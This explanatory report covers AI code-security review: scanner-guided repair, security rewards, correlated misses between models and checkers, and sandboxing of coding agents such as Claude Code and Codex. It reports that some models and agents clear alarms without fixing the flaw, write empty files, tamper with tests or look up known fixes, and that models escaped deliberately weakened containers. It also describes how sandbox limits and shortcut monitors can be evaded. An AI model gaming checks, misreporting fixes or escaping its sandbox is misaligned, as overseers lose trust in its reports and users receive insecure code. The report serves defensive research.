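External scanners used to compare code with fixed rules. An AI reviewer can also run attack tests and write the fix, so one product now covers several points where a defence could act. It is still an external check, but it may be less independent than a rule-based scanner. If a team has Claude write its code and Claude Security review it, the two may overlook the same things. An AI reviewer also reads text that an attacker may have written, although OpenAI says that a comment declaring a bug harmless doesn't fool Codex Security.

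Outsiders can't inspect an AI reviewer the way they can inspect a published rule. *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI released the source code of Codex Security's command-line tool in July 2026 but kept access to the scanner restricted. If OpenAI changes the underlying model, a project's results may change even though its code hasn't.

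An AI reviewer's opinion is a poor basis for a security gate because it varies from run to run, so the same change could pass one day and fail the next. A finding validated by a working attack is more useful, because the team can save the attack as a test and run it on every later change without calling the model again. The reviewer's search for flaws still varies, but the gate depends only on whether the saved attack works.

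## What happens when a model is optimised against a security check?

When developers optimise a model against a security check, its score on that check nearly always rises, but its code may become only slightly more secure, or no more secure. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It can happen at run time, when a tool reports a flaw, the model revises the code and the tool checks it again, or in training, when developers use the check's result as the model's reward. Checks that run the program remain more reliable under optimisation than checks that only read it, but they cover only the attacks that a person or model has proposed.

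### Clearing the alarm without fixing the flaw

In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of giving a model a scanner's findings as it writes code. In one method, Steering, the scanner Semgrep checks the code after each new line. If Semgrep flags a line, the system deletes everything from that line onwards, adds the warning and a suggested fix to the prompt, and has the model continue from there.

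Lunghi and colleagues ran Steering on RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks whose solutions tend to set off scanners. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's share of programs that worked and raised no alarms rose from 10.0% to 57.1%, but its share that worked and were secure rose only from 52.5% to 64.4%. With Qwen2.5-72B, the share that worked and raised no alarms rose from 19.2% to 44.3%, while the share that worked and were secure fell from 34.7% to 30.6%. Across the scanner-guided methods, the share of working programs with no alarms improved significantly in all 12 reported comparisons, but the share of working, secure programs did so in only 2.

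The security figures are approximate because a language model classified the programs as secure or insecure. Two human experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed with each other on only 66% of them.

Hidden flaws explain only part of the gap. Between 39% and 52% of the working programs that the scanners flagged were already secure, so clearing those alarms couldn't make them safer. Other programs stopped triggering the alarm but were still insecure, sometimes perhaps because of a different flaw. Much of DeepSeek's improvement also didn't depend on the scanner. The model reached 63.5% just by criticising and revising its own code, though this used far more computation than Steering.

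Models also follow a scanner's advice when it is wrong for the task. The BaxBench tasks require a server to accept connections from outside its container, but one Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this. Although told to put the task first, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's servers that the benchmark's attacks broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. This does not necessarily mean the code was more secure, because many of the servers had become unreachable, and the share that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%.

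On a third benchmark, SecEvalPlus, the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, which gave the models almost nothing to act on. Many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus, like the missing permission checks described earlier, leave no pattern for a rule to match.

### Scanners and learned judges as rewards

Training applies the same pressure over thousands of programs. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, built a reward called REAL from a static analyser and functional tests:

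$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

Here $r_{\text{quality}}$ is 1 if the analyser finds nothing and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{function}}$ is the share of functional tests that the code passes, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Code that doesn't run scores −1.

The functional tests were included because, in early experiments without them, the model learned to write empty files or only comments. In a later comparison, Yao and colleagues trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, on the analyser's results alone. Its code passed the analyser on 92.7% of tasks but passed the functional tests on only 7.3%. SecCoderX uses limits on length and structure to discourage the same shortcut.

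With the full reward, the 7B version's joint pass rate rose from 11.0% to 61.6%. But the same analyser supplied the reward and graded the result, so this score can't show whether the model learned to write secure code or just to avoid the patterns the analyser looks for. Lunghi and colleagues call this kind of circular grading an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

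A learned judge can replace the analyser. In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score each block of code from −1 (vulnerable) to 1 (secure) as soon as another model writes it. This is faster than running an analyser on finished programs, and they propose using the scores as a reward for reinforcement learning. However, the judge can miss vulnerabilities that its training labels miss. Some of those labels come from static analysers such as CodeQL. Others come from pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, in which Yu and colleagues label every part of the fixed function secure, even though fixing one vulnerability can leave another in place.

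### Judging what the program does

Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* that most AI-based checks pack too much into a single judgement. A model that reads source code must work out both what the program will do and whether that is safe, while one that writes a security test must think of an attack and state the correct response to it. Their system, FALCON, divides this work between an attacker and a verifier.

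The attacker is a language model that writes short attack scripts, called probes, usually 5 to 10 for each function the coding model changed. A probe calls the function with hostile input but doesn't include the expected result.

FALCON then checks that each probe tests the real code. A faulty probe might replace the function it is supposed to attack, or read a secret file itself and report that the program leaked it. In runs on SusVibes, the benchmark of repository tasks that Endor Labs also uses, FALCON rejected 11% of about 24,500 probes for flaws like these.

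The remaining probes run in a sandbox, which records what the program returned, the errors it raised, and the commands or network requests it attempted. The verifier judges this record without reading the source code. It looks first for crashes caused by memory errors, then applies 21 fixed rules, each checking for the effect of a particular weakness. For example, a probe can plant a file with a unique marker outside the directory the program is allowed to read. If the marker appears in the program's output, the program has read a file it shouldn't have. A language model judges only the records that the fixed rules leave undecided.

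If any record shows a violation, the coding model receives the probe, the record and the reason, and tries again. If no probe is valid, FALCON reports that it has no evidence, which it treats differently from a secure result.

### Five rounds of repair

Le and colleagues compared FALCON with three other kinds of feedback on CWEval's 119 tasks. GPT-5.4 mini wrote and revised the code over five rounds. The benchmark's own functional and security tests stayed hidden from the model and all four checks. The table shows the change from the first round to the fifth, in percentage points.

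| Source of feedback | Programs the check called secure | Joint pass rate on the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| AI judge reading the source code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| Attacker-written tests with expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 |

With FALCON, the joint pass rate rose from 61.3% to 86.6%, or 30 more tasks. The AI judge and the attacker-written tests are the clear cases of over-optimisation, because both showed steady progress that the hidden tests didn't confirm. CodeQL's reported gain was real but small, probably because CodeQL misses most vulnerable code.

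Although the AI judge's feedback produced no overall change, it raised the joint pass rate on Python tasks from 64% to 88% and lowered it on C++ tasks from 67% to 48%. Each language has only 19 to 31 tasks, so some of this could be chance.

FALCON also raised the joint pass rates of GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 on CWEval by about 24 points each. With up to five rounds of repair, GPT-5.4 nano scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 did with a single attempt.

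### Why the record is easier to judge

Le and colleagues tested the verifier separately on records of programs responding to CWEval's own test inputs, for which the right verdict was known.

| Check | Vulnerable cases caught | Safe cases flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL on source code | 33.6% | 18.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.2 on source code | 72.0% | 50.4% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.2 on the record | 99.8% | 23.9% | 88.0% |
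| FALCON, crash check and fixed rules only | 97.4% | 2.3% | 97.5% |
| FALCON, full verifier with GPT-5.2 | 99.8% | 2.7% | 98.6% |

The same model judged what a program had done far more accurately than it judged the source code. Some of its false alarms on source code may have been real flaws that the benchmark doesn't test for, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the full verifier, the fixed rules decided most of the records. Using GPT-5.2 only for the undecided ones cost about a fourteenth as much as having it read all the source code. CodeQL's recall was almost the same here as on the GPT-4o samples that Firouzi and Ghafari checked by hand.

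In this test, the benchmark supplied the attacks, whereas in ordinary use FALCON's attacker has to generate them, so the 98.6% doesn't mean that FALCON finds 98.6% of vulnerabilities. The cost comparison also leaves out the attacker.

### The same checks in training

Le and colleagues then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with different security rewards. Half of each reward came from functional tests and half from one or more security checks. The table shows joint pass rates on 164 tasks that the models hadn't trained on, graded by the benchmark's own tests.

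| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL (static analyser) | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM (learned judge) | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

All six rewards kept rising during training. But when the 3B model trained on REAL or SecCodePRM alone, its joint pass rate on the hidden tests eventually fell. A team that watched only the reward would have thought the model was still improving.

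Averaging REAL and SecCodePRM didn't solve the problem, but combining either one with FALCON worked better than using FALCON alone. Le and colleagues suggest that evidence from running the code limits over-optimisation, while the other reward offers useful guidance. That guidance could cover flaws that no probe triggers.

The choice of grader also affects these comparisons. Yao and colleagues reported a joint pass rate of 60.4% for REAL at 3B, graded by REAL's own analyser. Le and colleagues found a rate of 38.8% using tests that run the code. The two groups used different training algorithms, so the grader may not explain the whole difference. Yao and colleagues also tried security tests as a reward, but they did worse than the analyser. In both studies, the reward that most resembled the grader did best. Tests that run the code are still the better grader, because a failure shows the program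 doing something unsafe.

### Attacks that nobody tries

FALCON helped much less on large projects. Zhao and colleagues built SusVibes from 186 features in real Python projects, which average about 236,000 lines of code. In each case, the developers had written a vulnerable version and later fixed it, adding new tests that Zhao and colleagues turned into security tests. The vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests but fail the security tests, and the fixed version had to pass both. People checked every security test and rewrote those that would have rejected a different but equally secure design.

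FALCON raised joint pass rates on these tasks by only 3 to 5 points, averaged over three agent programs. The largest gain among four models was GPT-5.4's, from 20.3% to 25.3%. These averages don't show how often the attacker missed the flaw and how often the agent failed to fix one the attacker had found, though both probably limited the gains. When Zhao and colleagues told an older model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which type of weakness to avoid, its joint pass rate rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, so being told what to look for was not enough for that model.

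One SusVibes task, involving the password check in the web framework Django, shows how an attack can fall outside what a security check covers. Claude 4 Sonnet's version returned immediately when an account had no usable password, instead of taking about as long as an ordinary password check. An attacker who timed the responses could learn which usernames exist. The function always returned the right answer, so it would pass ordinary tests. FALCON instructs its attacker to write probes that don't depend on the clock, and none of its 21 fixed rules covers timing. FALCON could at best detect this flaw indirectly, for example by recording whether the slow step ran.

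Any check that runs a program can miss flaws, however accurately it judges the results, because a program can receive far more inputs than anyone can test. A flaw may appear only with one combination of input, settings and earlier actions. FALCON's secure verdict means only that no valid probe caused a violation that the verifier recognised. In a repair loop, that verdict also ends the repairs, so a flaw that the attacker misses stays in the code.

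Running more attacks exposes more violations, but with diminishing returns. On code that GPT-5.4 had written for CWEval, probes from the same model exposed a violation in 20.2% of programs with one probe each, 36.1% with about 8 and 40.3% with about 15. A weaker attacker, GPT-OSS-20B, never exceeded 16.8%. Success also depends on knowing what to look for. When GPT-5.4 was asked for two to five probes, a hint naming the wrong weakness cut its success rate from 26.9% to 16.8%.

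Running the program also can't supply an unstated policy, such as which files LocalAI should let a stranger read.

### Other kinds of coding reward

Over-optimisation also affects training unrelated to security. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained agents to fix ordinary bugs and rewarded them for passing tests. Some agents looked up the original fix online or tampered with the tests. As training continued, the pass rate could rise while the share of bugs fixed without shortcuts fell sharply.

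The team then added a monitor that read each agent's commands and penalised shortcuts. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of tasks that agents passed with a detected shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share they passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. These figures have the same weakness as REAL's, because the monitor that penalised the shortcuts also counted them. If an agent had learned a shortcut the monitor couldn't detect, its passes would have been counted as free of shortcuts. To reduce this risk, the team regularly had another agent review recent work for new shortcuts and added any it found to the monitor.

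Training a model to design web pages gave a result closer to FALCON's. When a judge scored pages from their source code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its score. A judge that also operated the page in a browser was much less vulnerable to this, and training with it produced better pages.

The Qwen Team argues that a good check must be cheap enough to use at scale, faithful to what people want and hard to exploit, and that most checks meet only two of these requirements. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit but cover only part of what people want. AI judges cover more but are easier to exploit, and human experts are too slow and expensive for training. The team concludes that no fixed reward keeps working as a model improves, so developers have to keep improving the check.

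FALCON does this only in part. Its attacker writes new probes in every round of repair. Doing the same during training would have taken too many resources, so Le and colleagues wrote one set of probes for each task, based on the untrained model's code, and reused it throughout. A model could learn to block those particular attacks while leaving the code open to others. Le and colleagues acknowledge this risk and plan to try replacing the probes periodically.

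## Do the model and its checkers miss the same flaws?

The model and its checkers often miss the same flaws. When two language models face the same security problem, they fail together more often than chance would predict. Scanners also miss some of these flaws, especially those that depend on an unstated policy. But the overlap is only partial, so a second layer still helps. Even the model that wrote a flaw will often recognise it when asked to review the code.

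### How shared failures weaken a defence

Suppose two layers check the same set of flaws. One misses a share $a$ of them and the other misses a share $b$. The share that gets past both is

$$ab + r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

The product $ab$ is the share of flaws that both layers would miss if their failures were independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. The failure correlation $r$ is 0 for independent layers and positive for layers that tend to miss the same flaws. The square root converts this correlation into a share of flaws. The terms $a(1-a)$ and $b(1-b)$ measure how much each layer's results vary from flaw to flaw, which is 0 for a layer that catches everything or nothing.

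Suppose one layer misses 20% of 1,000 flaws and another misses 30%. If their misses are independent, 60 flaws get past both. If the correlation between their misses, $r$, is 0.4, about 133 do. In the worst case, the weaker layer misses every flaw that the stronger one misses, so 200 get past both and adding the weaker layer catches no additional flaws.

In the hopeful case, the layers miss flaws independently and their miss rates multiply. Three layers that each miss 30% of flaws would then together miss only 2.7%. Negatively correlated misses would be even better, but each layer would have to be good at finding the flaws the others tend to miss.

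### Six models on the same tasks

The formula also works for models that write code, if a miss means failing to produce code that is both working and secure. Wu and colleagues published the counts needed to calculate $r$ for the Last Secure Code Benchmark.

| | GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded | GPT-5.6-Sol failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 succeeded | 62 | 51 | 113 |
| Claude Fable 5 failed | 49 | 288 | 337 |
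| Total | 111 | 339 | 450 |

If the two models failed independently, both would fail on about 254 tasks (337 × 339 / 450). Both failed on 288, so their failures correlate at $r \approx 0.41$.

The pattern is stronger across all six models, which solved 113, 111, 99, 96, 81 and 74 tasks.

| Models that solved the task | Actual number of tasks | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 252 | 107 |
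| 1 | 62 | 174 |
| 2 | 35 | 118 |
| 3 | 22 | 42 |
| 4 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 22 | 1 |
| All 6 | 19 | 0 |

Shared difficulty explains part of this. If half the tasks were too hard for any model, and each model had an independent 50% chance on each of the rest, each would solve 25% of all tasks, about the same as the best models here. The results of two such models would have a correlation of 0.33, even though the models had no habits in common and neither influenced the other.

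The kind of weakness explains only a little of the difficulty. Assuming that models fail independently within each of the benchmark's eight weakness families, instead of across all tasks, raises the expected number of tasks that no model solves from 107 to only about 129. The rest must come from differences between individual tasks or from habits that the models share, such as reproducing a project's published code from memory.

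Of Claude Fable 5's 337 failures, 40 were on tasks where its code didn't work, so these counts don't measure security alone. Each vulnerability appears in three tasks, so the benchmark has fewer separate cases than tasks.

Wu and colleagues argue that a second model reviewing the first would cover more than either alone. The two leading models together solved 162 tasks, 49 more than Claude Fable 5 alone. But reaching that total requires picking the right answer for each task, which Wu and colleagues could do only because they had the test results. Reviewing code also differs from writing it, since a model may notice a flaw in finished code that it would have written itself, or overlook one in another model's work that it would have avoided.

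### Models reviewing their own code

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested whether models recognise their own flaws. Five models wrote 250 programs from 50 prompts, and the researchers checked them with their company's analysis tool. In 90 programs, a constraint solver found a specific input that would trigger a flaw. A typical example is a C function that reserves memory for a list without checking whether the size calculation can overflow. If it overflows, the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it.

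The researchers then asked each model to review the programs it had written for security flaws. The models recognised 70 of 89 flaws, or 79%, with one review lost to a timeout. GPT-4o did worst, recognising 12 of its 18, and Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its own. Because each model reviewed its own code, the 79% already reflects any tendency to miss the kinds of flaws it writes.

Asking for secure code at the start helped much less, lowering the share of programs that the tool flagged from 64.8% to 60.8%. For these models, a separate review brought out knowledge that the initial instruction mostly didn't.

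*SPLASH* (2026) proposes that this happens because a model can't review a program it is still writing. Its method has a model read the finished program and measures how unlikely the model is to copy each token under a security-review prompt. It then subtracts the same measurement under a style-review prompt, so that merely ugly code doesn't count as insecure. Either the model that wrote the program or a different one can do this audit.

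Thinking about security while writing code is not enough, however. *SecReason* (2026) examined the reasoning that models wrote before producing working but insecure code for CWEval. Between 17% and 67% of this reasoning mentioned security, depending on the model. In one example, a model also reviewed its draft and still missed what it had left out.

The 79% is also hard to interpret because the review test included no safe programs. A model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. Llama 3.3, which recognised 14 of its 17 flaws here, called every program vulnerable in the test by Dai and colleagues. The models are old, and about three-quarters of the flaws were in C programs, so the result provides little evidence about unstated policies.

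### Adding a reviewer from another company

If a model can find most of its own flaws, a different model might find some of the rest. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* with 30 short works by Claude Opus 4.6: 10 pieces of code, 10 tutorials and 10 presentation scripts. Claude planted five errors in each work. Different models then reviewed the works in new sessions, without seeing the original request.

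| Reviews | Planted errors found, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| One by Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 (42.7%) |
| Two by Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 (42.7%) |
| One by each | 85 (56.7%) |
| One by each, plus one by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 (58.0%) |

One review from each of the two models found more errors than two reviews from Claude, but the models still missed many of the same errors. They both missed the same 65 errors, compared with the 54 expected if their misses were independent, and the correlation between their misses was about $r = 0.31$. Adding a third model caught almost no additional errors.

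The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude, rather than from pairing two different models. GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors as two Claude reviews combined. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on 29 of the works. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment has other weaknesses. It is the work of one author, and the planted errors were mostly factual mistakes, contradictions and omissions, not security flaws. A program scored the reviews and could give credit for naming the right line, even if the reviewer had misunderstood the problem. The program also compared the wording with a Korean answer key. In the main comparison, 20 of the 30 Claude reviews were in English, which may have lowered Claude's score. Claude's results varied widely, from 29 to 56 errors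 over three rounds.

On code alone, Claude's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 40.7%, slightly better than the 37.2% GPT-5.4 scored when it also saw the original request. Across all the works, starting a new session raised Claude's F1 only slightly, from 27.1% in the session where it had done the writing to 28.6%. Asking it to look again in the same conversation lowered the score to 21.7%.

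The overlap in what reviewers miss also depends on the flaws. *CyberDual* (2026) tested AI reviewers on attacks planted in software changes. Two Claude models missed mostly the same attacks in one setting, while three reviewers missed mostly different ones in another.

### Shared mistakes outside code review

Models make similar mistakes on other subjects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When a strong model writes the code, a stronger reviewing model may therefore make mistakes more like the writer's.

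The 60% can't be used as $r$ in the formula, because it measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. The same researchers also tested models as judges, which is more directly relevant to code review. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. An AI reviewer might likewise approve a flaw that it would have written itself.

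Taking a majority vote doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the others often outvoted it. A security gate can instead block a change if any reviewer objects, which catches more flaws but also means that any reviewer's false alarm blocks the change.

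Human programmers share mistakes too. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. If they did, taking the majority result from several versions would make a system much more reliable. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote their own version of the same anti-missile program without discussing it with one another. The researchers ran every version on a million test cases.

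Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from both universities had the same faults, and the researchers didn't think the specification was to blame. One of their explanations was that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. That may also be true of the Last Secure Code Benchmark.

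Some supporters of multi-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that extra versions may help less than they would if the versions failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students and found that combining versions made the result more reliable on average.

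### Scanners and AI reviewers

A few studies have directly compared the flaws that rule-based scanners and language models miss, with conflicting results. The two work very differently, so one might expect them to miss different flaws.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that the scanners CodeQL, Semgrep and SpotBugs detected few vulnerabilities that the AI tools had missed. For path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the permitted directory, CodeQL found at most three vulnerabilities that the other tools missed. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found many of the same vulnerabilities.

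Snyk, which sells the scanner Snyk Code, reached a different conclusion. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026), Snyk Code found 89 of 108 reference vulnerabilities, while three configurations of Codex Security found between 34 and 45. Much of the difference among those three came from which line of code they reported rather than whether they noticed the vulnerability. No single tool found everything the tools found collectively, but Snyk Code and one AI reviewer together did.

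In an earlier Snyk study, *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude on ten small JavaScript applications, five times each, and compared the results with 44 findings from Snyk Code. Every configuration found all the command injection and SQL injection flaws on that list, but only about half of the path traversal flaws and at most 48% of the missing resource limits. Claude tended to report one example of a repeated flaw and overlook the others, which a scanner's data-flow analysis lists systematically.

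Claude also found a flaw that Snyk Code had missed in one application, where a delete function put an ID straight into a database command. All 25 Claude runs reported it. In another application, all 25 runs reported SQL injection in a function that only printed the command and never ran it, so there was no vulnerability. Repeating a review therefore doesn't always correct its misses or false alarms.

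These studies' results differ partly because they chose their flaws in different ways. Tal and colleagues counted only flaws that Snyk Code had found, so by definition the scanner missed nothing. Tests that use published vulnerabilities, which have already got past a project's own checks, favour AI reviewers. In *LLMSec-AV* (2026), a study of self-driving software, models found between 22% and 76% of 46 weak spots that developers had later fixed, while CodeQL and Semgrep found none. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a language model found three of four known flaws in website plugins, and Semgrep again found none.

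Scanners also missed almost all the flaws in Blain and Noiseux's study. CodeQL found none of the 90, and Semgrep flagged two, both because the code also used a risky text function. When a scanner misses every flaw, $r$ is undefined and the scanner adds nothing to the review.

None of these results gives a reliable general value of $r$ for a scanner and an AI reviewer. Measuring it would require a set of flaws chosen independently of both tools, with counts of how many each tool found, how many both found, and how many neither found.

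Scanners can also overlook the same flaws as the model that wrote the code, such as missing permission checks and, as Lunghi and colleagues note, mistakes in business logic. This can happen even if the scanner and the model are otherwise unrelated, because neither has been given the policy that the code should follow. Training a model against a scanner can make their blind spots more correlated, since it mainly removes the flaws that the scanner can detect.

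### Checking code against a specification

Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, argues that adding more reviewers can't supply this missing information, because a reviewer that has only the code can't compare it with what the owner wanted. Using a model from a different company may make shared mistakes less common, but it doesn't reveal the owner's intentions. Zietsman would therefore start with an executable specification, a set of tests that define what the code must do in each situation. AI reviewers would focus on what tests handle badly, such as whether a change fits the design of the whole system.

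He tried this on a small scale. Claude found all five textbook programming errors in every run without a specification. This limits the argument, because review can work without a specification when the error is visible in the code itself.

Errors that break rules from specialised fields were harder to detect. Zietsman planted five such errors and had four AI tools review each one five times. The table shows how often each tool found the errors.

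| Rule | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Start of the gas industry's day | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Check digit in a ship's ID number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Electricity billing | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

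Using a different model helped with the fuel rule, where the code had swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. Every time, Gemini flagged the swap and Claude reported that the values were correct. No choice of model would have helped with the diagnosis codes.

The executable specification caught all five errors, but Zietsman had written its tests knowing where the errors were. The experiment is tiny, none of the errors were security flaws, and Amazon Q ran on a Claude model. But the experiment resembles the problem with unstated policies. In an earlier version, comments in the code stated the rules, so Claude could compare the code with them. Writing down a policy can therefore help both AI reviewers and tests.

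For LocalAI, the specification could include a test that requests a file outside the models directory and passes only if the program refuses. That test would work whichever model wrote or reviewed the code. But Zietsman acknowledges that tests built on a mistaken specification will pass code that behaves wrongly. If the coding model also writes the specification, it may leave the same policy out of both the specification and the code.

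## What do sandboxes and permissions protect?

A sandbox around a coding agent protects the developer's files, credentials and network while the agent works. The people who later use the software need a separate sandbox around the finished program. Unlike a scanner or a reviewer, this second sandbox can help even if nobody has found the program's flaws.

### How a sandbox confines an agent

By default, a coding agent on a developer's computer can do anything the developer can. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains how OpenAI restricts this. When Codex runs a command, the operating system starts it with reduced permissions, and every program the command starts inherits the same limits. If the agent runs a test suite and one test tries to overwrite the developer's photographs, the operating system blocks the write.

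File limits usually restrict writing more than reading. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands change files only in the project folder and a temporary folder, but lets them read almost the whole computer, including files containing passwords and access keys unless the user protects them. Even in the project folder, commands can't change some files, such as Claude Code's settings and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. A command that could edit these might give itself more permissions or leave behind code that later runs outside the sandbox.

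On Linux, the same sandbox gives commands no direct network connection. Their traffic has to go through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of allowed sites. By default the proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so allowing a broad site such as GitHub can leave a way to send data out. File and network limits depend on each other, because an agent without network limits could send out any key it can read, and one without file limits could alter the system to get network access.

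The operating system has to enforce these limits, because a program can ignore a setting. OpenAI's first Windows sandbox used settings that pointed web traffic at a dead address. This stopped most ordinary tools from connecting, but a program that opened its own connection could still reach the internet. The current version runs commands as a separate Windows user, and the firewall blocks that user's connections.

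The safest place for a credential is outside the sandbox. Claude Code has an optional setting that gives commands a placeholder instead of the real key, which a proxy substitutes only in requests to approved sites. This prevents theft of the key, but the agent can still do whatever the key permits at those sites. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a separate proxy holds the user's GitHub token. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it prepares the environment and removes them before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

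Cloud services can also give each task a fresh environment, so that damage from one task doesn't affect the next. But OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains that Codex caches prepared environments and, for business customers, shares the cache among everyone with access to the environment. Anything harmful that entered during setup could reappear in later tasks. A fresh environment is less practical on a developer's own computer. OpenAI considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, but rejected it partly because Codex needs the developer's actual files and tools.

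### Containers, virtual machines and operating-system rules

The sandboxes described so far for a developer's own computer rely on operating-system rules. A team can instead put the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine.

| Method | What it isolates | What the agent still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | Individual commands, or one program and everything it starts | The same system, with some files and connections blocked |
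| Container | The whole agent, with its own view of files, processes and the network | The kernel (the core of the operating system) and any folders the user shares |
| Virtual machine | The whole agent, with its own kernel | The physical hardware and any folders the user shares |

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's own tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do helper programs such as local MCP (Model Context Protocol) servers, which connect the agent to outside tools. A sandbox rule that stops commands from reading a password file therefore doesn't stop the agent's file-reading tool, which follows separate permissions. For this reason, Anthropic considers the sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work and recommends isolating the whole process. It says a dedicated virtual machine gives the strongest separation.

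A shared kernel weakens containers, and so do flaws in the software that runs them. In 2024, researchers disclosed a flaw in runc, a widely used program for starting containers, that let a malicious container reach the host's files. In *SandboxEscapeBench* (2026), capable AI models found and exploited weaknesses deliberately added to their containers. This doesn't show that the same models could escape from a well-configured container.

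### The default settings of Claude Code and Codex

A sandbox limits what an action can reach, while a permission setting determines whether the action may start. The two main agents combine these controls differently. The table shows the defaults for an interactive session on the developer's computer, with Codex working in a project under version control.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Off | On |
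| Files that commands can change | No sandbox limit | The project folder and temporary folders |
| Files that commands can read | No sandbox limit | Almost all |
| Network access for commands | No sandbox limit | Off |
| Who reviews risky actions | A second AI model | The user |

Codex runs ordinary work inside its sandbox without asking the user, but asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists fewer approval prompts as one benefit of this design. A user can have a reviewing agent answer the requests instead, but that agent sees only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that OpenAI has removed a shortcut that many scripts used to run Codex in its sandbox with no approval prompts.

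Claude Code used to ask the user before most edits, commands and network connections. Terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan now start by default in auto mode, in which a second model checks actions and blocks those that go beyond the user's request or seem to follow hostile instructions. The exception is organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. Runs with no user present start in the older manual mode, and Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged approval in advance.

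So Codex relies mainly on a fixed boundary, and Claude Code relies on a judgement about each action. A judgement can take context into account, such as whether the user asked for a deletion, but it can be wrong. In tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the checking model missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) acknowledges that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems. A boundary holds whatever the model runs, but it allows every harmful action that stays inside it, such as deleting the project's own files.

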